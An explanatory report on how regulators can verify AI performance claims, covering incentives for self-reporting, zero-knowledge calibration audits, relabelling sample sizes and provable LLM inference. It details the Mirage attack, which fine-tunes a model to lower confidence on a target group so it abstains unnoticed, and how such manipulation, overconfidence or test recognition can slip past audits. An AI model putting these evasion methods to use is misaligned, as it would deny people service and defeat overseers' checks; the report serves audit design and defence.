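| Hard braking | The system brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Little, since sensors measure it |
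| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops and needs manual intervention | Little |
| Police notices | An officer alleges a traffic violation | None over whether the officer issues one |

Companies send the first three every month, along with the miles driven. The California DMV rules close two familiar gaps. A company must report a system failure even if its simulations predict that the car would have avoided a crash, so it can't use simulations to justify leaving failures out. It must also state when it has nothing to report, and it can be held to that statement.

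The new measures also have weaknesses. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, although some may have prevented a crash. A company could also tune its cars to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared, just under the limit, even where harder braking would be safer. Police notices help because they don't depend on the company's measurements. For the hospital classifier, patients' complaints and later cancer diagnoses could provide a similar independent check, though much more slowly.

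### Making honest reports pay

A regulator can change these incentives without knowing which trick a company might use. The economics of self-reporting starts from a simple comparison. Let $r$ be what it costs a company to report a decline now, $c$ what the same decline costs it if the regulator finds out later, $q$ the chance that the regulator finds out, and $F$ the fine for hiding it. An honest report is the cheaper choice if

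$$r<q\,(c+F)$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the audit, repairs and lost sales cost £200,000 whether the company reports the decline or the regulator discovers it. If the regulator discovers one hidden decline in five, the fine for hiding has to exceed £800,000 to make reporting cheaper on average.

**Rewards for early reporting** reduce $r$. If a company that reports within two days faces only the 400 additional checks at first, and its cost falls to £100,000, a fine above £300,000 is enough. Begley and colleagues cite the economists Kaplow and Shavell, who showed in 1994 that combining self-reporting with random audits and punishment can be the best arrangement in several settings. This theoretical result gives a regulator good reason to try a discount, but it doesn't estimate how many more companies would report.

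Begley and colleagues also point out that the theory doesn't account for the possibility that money is worth more to a company when it reports than when it might pay a fine. A start-up about to run out of cash may treat £200,000 today as equivalent to £400,000 next year. The fine needed to deter it then rises from £800,000 to £1.8 million, and the company may not survive long enough to pay. Fines are therefore weakest against the companies with the strongest motive to hide a problem. A deposit paid at approval, or the power to restrict sales immediately, would work better against them.

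A discount for prompt reporting should reduce the penalty and make the regulator's first response less intrusive, but the company should still have to repair the classifier and reread the scans of patients who may have had a wrong result. Otherwise, a company could promptly report every decline in the classifier's performance without fixing any of them.

**Protection for honest reports** matters because the people who notice a problem often don't decide whether to report it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recall in *Outsider Oversight* that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked publication of their criticisms of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. A trigger should protect employees who bypass their managers to report an alarm. It should also let a hospital notify the regulator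 directly, even if its contract with the company requires confidentiality.

The company itself needs a narrower protection. A notice of ten errors in 100 checks is usually a false alarm, so it should not be treated as an admission that the classifier is faulty. If competitors or claimants could use every notice as an admission, the company's lawyers would advise it to measure as little as possible. The protection should cover only the notice, so that a patient can still sue over a missed tumour.

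Penalties for late reports are easier to enforce than penalties for manipulation, because the regulator doesn't have to prove intent or harm if the record shows the day the count reached ten. California, for example, suspended one company's testing licence in February 2021 for failing to submit a disengagement report despite testing on public roads, according to The Robot Report. Under the current rules, the state can also suspend or restrict a permit solely because a company failed to answer a request for information on time.

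The regulator can base the penalty for late reporting on the harm the delay causes. On the earlier cost figures, a site at 8% causes £36,000 of additional harm for each week of delay. If the regulator detects only one late report in five, the penalty has to be five times as high, or £180,000 a week, for the company to bear the full expected cost. But this penalty applies only after somebody has counted ten errors, so a company can avoid it by skipping checks to keep the count below ten. The regulator therefore has to penalise missing checks as well, as the Basel rule does with missing forecasts.

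All of these amounts depend heavily on the chance of discovery. If the regulator found half of all hidden declines, a fine of just over £200,000 would deter companies from hiding them as well as an £800,000 fine does when it finds a fifth, even without a discount for early reporting.

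## Verifying what a company reports

Suppose the company behind the hospital classifier reports a 5% error rate and an average confidence of 95% at one site. Before relying on these figures, a regulator needs to know four things:

- **Source.** Did the figures come from the model that the hospital uses, or from a better version kept for tests?
- **Calculation.** Did the company compute them correctly?
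- **Cases.** Were the scans behind them representative of the site's patients?
- **Meaning.** Does the signal track error? A correctly computed confidence of 95% is no use if it stays there while errors rise.

Cryptography can verify the source of a reported figure and how it was calculated, but not whether the cases were representative or whether the signal tracks error. Checking those requires someone to look at real scans.

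### How Mirage lowers confidence

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows how a company could misuse abstention to turn people away. A lender that openly rejects an unwelcome group risks a discrimination case. If its model instead reports low confidence about those applicants, the lender can send them into a long manual review, and many will give up. A regulator who counts rejections will see few of these applicants.

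Their attack, Mirage, starts with a trained and calibrated model. The company picks a target group and trains the model a little further. For everyone else, training rewards confident right answers as usual. For the target group, it pushes the model's probabilities towards fixed values. With $C$ possible answers, the right answer should get

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and each wrong answer $(1-\varepsilon)/C$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much confidence remains. (It has nothing to do with the tolerance that had the same symbol earlier.)

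The hospital classifier chooses between two answers, so with $\varepsilon=0.15$ it gives the right answer 57.5% and the wrong one 42.5%. It still chooses correctly, so an accuracy test would find nothing wrong, but if it abstains below 70% confidence, it will abstain on nearly everyone in the group.

In one experiment, a classifier sorted the CIFAR-100 collection of photographs into 20 categories, and the attack targeted willows, which made up 1% of the images. The attack barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 83.98% to 83.92%, and accuracy on willows rose slightly, from 91.98% to 92.15%. But the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.066 to 0.182. An attacker can't push confidence all the way down without an ordinary accuracy test revealing it. At $\varepsilon=0$ the model started to guess, and its accuracy on willows fell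 to 6%.

Rabanser and colleagues also prove that someone can alter any feed-forward network so that its raw scores change in a chosen region of inputs and stay the same everywhere else. Proof that a hidden model ran correctly is not enough, because someone may have altered the model itself.

### Checking a model without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a hidden piece of information has a certain property, without revealing anything else about it. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, while a dishonest one has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted.

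In Confidential Guardian, the defence that Rabanser and colleagues propose, the hidden information is the model. The company has to prove that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on a set of reference cases:

1. **Commit.** The company fixes its model cryptographically, which works like sealing it in an envelope. The company can't change the model afterwards, and the auditor can't see it. The company fixes the reference cases and their right answers in the same way.
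2. **Run.** For each case, the company proves that the sealed model produces a certain list of probabilities. The largest one gives the model's answer and its confidence.
3. **Sort.** The protocol puts the cases into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. For each bin it keeps three hidden totals: the number of cases, the sum of their confidences, and the number of right answers.
4. **Compare.** The company proves that the gap between accuracy and average confidence in every bin is below a public limit, $\alpha$.
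5. **Reveal.** The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

If $g_b$ is the gap in bin $b$, the condition in step 4 is

$$g_b=\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every bin } b$$

The ECE averages these gaps, so testing each bin separately matters when the target group is small. Suppose the hospital company lowers confidence to 57.5% for 10 in every 1,000 patients, and the classifier classifies 95% of them correctly. The ECE rises by only about 0.4 percentage points, but if no other patients are in their bin, the gap there is 37.5 points.

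The table shows the main results. The gap in the last column but one is for the bin that the attack targeted.

| Data | Target group | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | One region | 5.3% | 97.62%, 97.58% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.033 s |
| Loans | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 s |
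| Incomes | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 s |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Willows | 1.0% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 | Under 333 s |
| Faces, sorted by age | White men | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 s |

The result for willows probably overstates how well the defence works. Because willows are 1% of the images, changing their confidence can move the ECE by at most two points. The reported rise was nearly 12 points, so the additional training must also have changed confidence on other images. A more careful attacker would raise the ECE less and be harder to detect.

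Proof time is a serious obstacle for images. At 333 seconds per scan, a proof on 1,000 reference scans would take nearly four days and transfer more than a terabyte of data. That may be acceptable once for each new version of a classifier, but proving the classifier's answers on one week's 40,000 scans would take 22 weeks. These times are estimates that combine two software tools, with one laptop running both the company's and the auditor's sides of the proof, so better hardware should shorten them.

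### What the calibration audit can miss

The audit can't detect a gap in cases that the reference set leaves out. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the target group from the set, the attack became steadily harder to detect. If the hospital company targeted patients with metal implants and the reference set included none, the proof would be valid and the classifier would probably pass. So it matters who supplies the set. The protocol also works with cases that the company provides and keeps hidden, which takes fewer resources, but the auditor then has to trust the company to choose them fairly.

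A small target group can also be hard to detect among patients for whom the classifier's low confidence is justified. Suppose the 10 targeted patients share the 50–60% bin with 40 others for whom the classifier is right only 57.5% of the time. It is then right about 65% of the patients in the bin, and the gap between its accuracy and its confidence shrinks from 37.5 points to 7.5. In a bin of 50 cases, chance alone often produces a gap of seven points.

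Choosing $\alpha$ is therefore hard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE between 0.01 and 0.03. At a limit of 0.03, three of the honest models in the table would fail and two of the manipulated ones would pass, so each of the five datasets would have at least one wrong verdict. They also recommend first measuring the usual calibration error in each field and setting a higher limit for images. Somebody independent has to measure it, or the company could argue for a limit that its own model meets.

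The attacker can also choose a milder setting. With $\varepsilon=0.8$, the ECE on the photographs was 0.068, almost the same as before the attack. But the model's confidence about willows would be about 81%, so it would abstain on them only if its cut-off were higher than that. A regulator can make mild attacks useless by approving the abstention cut-off along with the model.

A failed audit doesn't prove intent, because a new scanner or careless training can also spoil calibration. The experiments began with newly calibrated models, so any later gap came from the attack, but a real auditor can't assume that the model was well calibrated to begin with. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failure should lead to further investigation. A useful next step would be to compare the sealed model with earlier versions. If confidence for one group fell after an update while accuracy for that group stayed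 the same, the company should have to explain the update.

### Would it catch overconfidence?

A company that wants to avoid an alarm has the opposite motive from the lender, because it wants its model's confidence to stay high while errors increase. Rabanser notes that manipulating uncertainty can hide errors as well as deny service, but the Mirage experiments tested only lowered confidence.

In principle the audit detects both overconfidence and underconfidence, because $g_b$ ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a company changes the temperature so that answers with 70% accuracy show 84% confidence, the gap is 14 points and the classifier fails the audit.

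Overconfidence about one group is much harder to find than underconfidence because it moves the victims into the most crowded bin, instead of one with few other cases where they would stand out. Suppose the classifier gives every scan 95% confidence but is wrong on 5% of scans from 900 ordinary patients and 20% of scans from 100 patients with implants. Accuracy in the bin is 93.5%, only 1.5 points below the stated confidence. For the implant patients alone, the gap is 15 points. To find this kind of manipulation, an auditor has to run the test separately on each group of patients that matters.

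Old reference cases can also mislead an auditor, because a classifier can be calibrated on last year's scans and overconfident on this week's, as the experiments on calibration under drift suggest. The auditor therefore needs recent cases with known answers. But with a random sample of such cases, the auditor can calculate the error rate directly and hardly needs confidence as a signal. The proof is therefore most useful for checking abstention, where confidence itself decides how the system treats people.

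### Simpler checks

**Reference sets held by the regulator.** The regulator could keep 1,000 labelled scans secret and pass some through a hospital's system as if they belonged to ordinary patients. This tests the deployed model without relying on calculations the company could falsify. The scans have to look ordinary so that the system can't recognise the test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

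A fixed test set will reveal an undeclared change to a locked model but not drift, so the regulator also has to test on recent scans. Government tests can still miss serious problems. NIST regularly tested face recognition but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, according to Raji and colleagues. Until then, NIST had missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

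**Tamper-evident logs.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a digital record that changes whenever the record changes. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The hospital sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator each day, which takes almost no time and reveals no patient data.

The log prevents later changes to entries, though it can't prevent a false entry. It preserves the date on which the count reached ten errors, which is when the reporting deadline began to run. It also protects the random sample. The hospital records the list of the week's 1,000 scans before the regulator draws the 100 that experts will check, so nobody can remove difficult scans after learning which ones the experts will see.

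If the log includes the classifier's scores, an auditor can also use it to check that they came from the sealed model. The auditor picks 50 old scans at random, and the company runs the sealed model on them. If another model had read 10% of the site's scans, there is a 99.5% chance that the 50 would include at least one of them, and its logged score would probably not match the new one.

In independent relabelling, readers whom the company doesn't pay check a random sample of scans without seeing the classifier's answers or earlier verdicts. They can reread scans that the site's experts checked to see whether those experts missed errors, or read new scans to see whether the reported rate is right.

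**Outside monitoring services.** A monitoring company can collect answers directly from the hospital, so the provider never handles the figures. However, Raji and colleagues warn that auditors may lose their independence when the audited company selects or pays them, and that even a good audit can mislead if the company controls what gets published. To keep the service independent, a regulator could assign it from an approved list and pay for it through a levy on all providers.

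**Inspection.** An inspector can visit a site, compare the log with the hospital's records and talk to staff. Regulators in the fields that Raji and colleagues surveyed have limited staff and tend to inspect after a complaint or where they expect high risk. Companies that hide a problem well generate few complaints, so some inspections should be random.

| Check | Source | Calculation | Cases | Meaning |
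|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge calibration proof | Only if the hospital's answers match the sealed model | Yes | No | Only on the reference cases |
| Regulator-held reference set | Yes, if the scans look ordinary | Yes | Only with frequent new scans | Only on those scans |
| Tamper-evident log | Yes, if it includes scores that an auditor can reproduce | An auditor can repeat it | Prevents later selection | No |
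| Independent relabelling | Yes, since it uses the answers that the hospital received | Yes | Yes, if the regulator draws them | Yes |
| Outside service | Yes, if it connects directly to the hospital | Yes | Depends on who chooses them | Only with labelled cases |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes | Can uncover missing records | No |

### How many cases to relabel

Independent relabelling is the only check in the table that covers all four points, and it needs no cryptography. Its cost depends on how many scans the readers must check to distinguish a claimed error rate $p_0$ from a worse one, $p_1$. A regulator might accept a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest figure and want an 80% chance of exposing a false one. The usual approximation is

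$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a claimed 5% and a true 8%,

$$n=\left(\frac{0.3585+0.2284}{0.03}\right)^2\approx383$$

So about 380 scans are enough, and one reader would need 32 hours to check them. The readers reject the company's figure if they find 27 or more errors. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact chance of catching a site with an 8% error rate is slightly lower, at about 78%.

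The calculation assumes that the readers are always right. If they misjudge 2% of scans, then at a site that correctly reports a 5% error rate, they would count about 6.8% of scans as errors and reject the company's figure nearly half the time. A second reader should therefore check every apparent error, and a third should settle disagreements.

Even an accurate finding of 8% doesn't show that the company lied, because the error rate may have risen without its knowledge. The site's earlier records provide better evidence. If its experts recorded five errors among 100 scans and the independent readers find 12 among the same 100, the auditor can review each of the seven disputed scans. Experts may honestly disagree about faint tumours, but obvious ones suggest that somebody lowered the count.

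### What makes concealment unprofitable

As in the discussion of self-reporting, concealment benefits a company unless the chance of discovery, multiplied by the total amount the company loses if discovered, exceeds the gain from concealment. That discussion assumed the chance of discovery, but with relabelling audits the regulator can calculate it.

Suppose the regulator picks two of the 40 sites at random each month and has readers check 383 scans at each. If the company hides an 8% error rate at every site, the chance that at least one audit exposes it in the first month is $1-0.22^2$, or 95%. If only one site has an 8% error rate, the chance of exposing it is $0.05\times0.78$, or 3.9%, each month and 38% over a year.

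With the earlier invented figure of £200,000 for the audit, repairs and lost sales that an honest report would bring, the fines needed are:

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Cost of discovery needed | Fine needed on top of the £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site at 8%, audits for one month | 95% | £210,000 | £10,000 |
| One site at 8%, audits for one year | 38% | £530,000 | £330,000 |
| The earlier assumption | 20% | £1,000,000 | £800,000 |

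The audits make a network-wide deception almost certain to fail, and they take only 766 hours of reading a year, about 4% of the time that the sites' experts already spend on weekly checks. Deterring a company from hiding a problem at a single site still requires a substantial fine, or audits that focus on sites with other warning signs.

With 24 audits a year, about one honest site a year will reach 27 errors by chance, so a regulator should require a second sample before it accuses anyone. An honest site fails both samples in only about one case in 400. But a site with an 8% error rate fails both just 61% of the time, so requiring a second sample also makes the regulator less likely to catch a dishonest site.

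### Patient privacy and trade secrets

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the model confidential, but patients' privacy needs separate protection. In the main version of Confidential Guardian, both the company and the auditor see the reference cases, so hospitals have to remove names and other identifying details or use scans from patients who consented. Relabelling exposes the scans to additional readers, who could work inside the hospital's own system so that only their labels leave the hospital.

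Relabelling and secret test scans don't expose a company's trade secrets, because they require only the system's answers, which the hospital already has. Companies may object that deeper checks would expose them, but Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter premises or read accounts. An inspector with a legal duty of secrecy could examine the hospital classifier in the same way, with far less computation than a cryptographic proof that takes 333 seconds per scan. Cryptography makes more sense where the company and the auditor have no such legal relationship, for instance when they are in different countries.

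### Proofs for large language models

A company that sells a hospital assistant could replace the approved language model with a cheaper one, and doctors might not be able to tell from the replies. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), it is technically feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that the model in service is the one outsiders evaluated.

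Until recently, generating these proofs took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token from a model with 7 billion parameters, and an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from one with 13 billion. Proofs can still take minutes for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for 16 tokens took 104 seconds on average with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds with a larger one.

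Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic built with collaborators and Help Net Security describes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The other is Sable, which Solberg presents in *Sable* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
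| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |
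| Covers random sampling of words | No | Yes |

The developers measured their own systems on different hardware and models, so the columns don't show which system is faster in general. The improvement over earlier work is clear, though. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At FlashProve's speed, the same task would take about nine seconds.

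Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae reports that the time a proof takes might also reveal something about the weights.

Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies with the hardware. Solberg found that this version's first choice matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions in one test. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A mismatch with an ordinary reply is therefore not evidence of fraud. For the proofs to cover customers' replies, the provider would have to serve the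 whole-number version, and the regulator would have to evaluate that version before approving it.

Neither system is ready to support a penalty. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's published description, formally verified protocol and working code match. Ticong reports that the code is an unmaintained research release and that Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

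A regulator can require proofs for a random sample of replies. The provider would first fix a log of all its replies, and the regulator would then draw one in 1,000 at random for the provider to prove. Each proof takes 72 to 94 times the normal computing time, so this would add 7% to 9% to the provider's total computing time. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 500 such proofs would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

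Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to fingerprints of all the numbers the model computed while producing its answer, and the verifier checks the calculation along one path through the network. Committing to the fingerprints took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system on a model with 7 billion parameters. But one check covers only a small part of the calculation, and it reveals some of the model's weights.

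Some proofs cover a test instead of live replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. At the slowest time, proofs for a regulator's 1,000 test questions would take about 36 hours. This could suit an annual audit if the provider also showed that it serves the same model to customers.

None of these proofs shows that a reply is right. If the approved model leaves an emergency instruction out of a clinical note, the proof will correctly confirm that the approved model wrote the note. Clinicians still have to read a random sample of notes to find such omissions.
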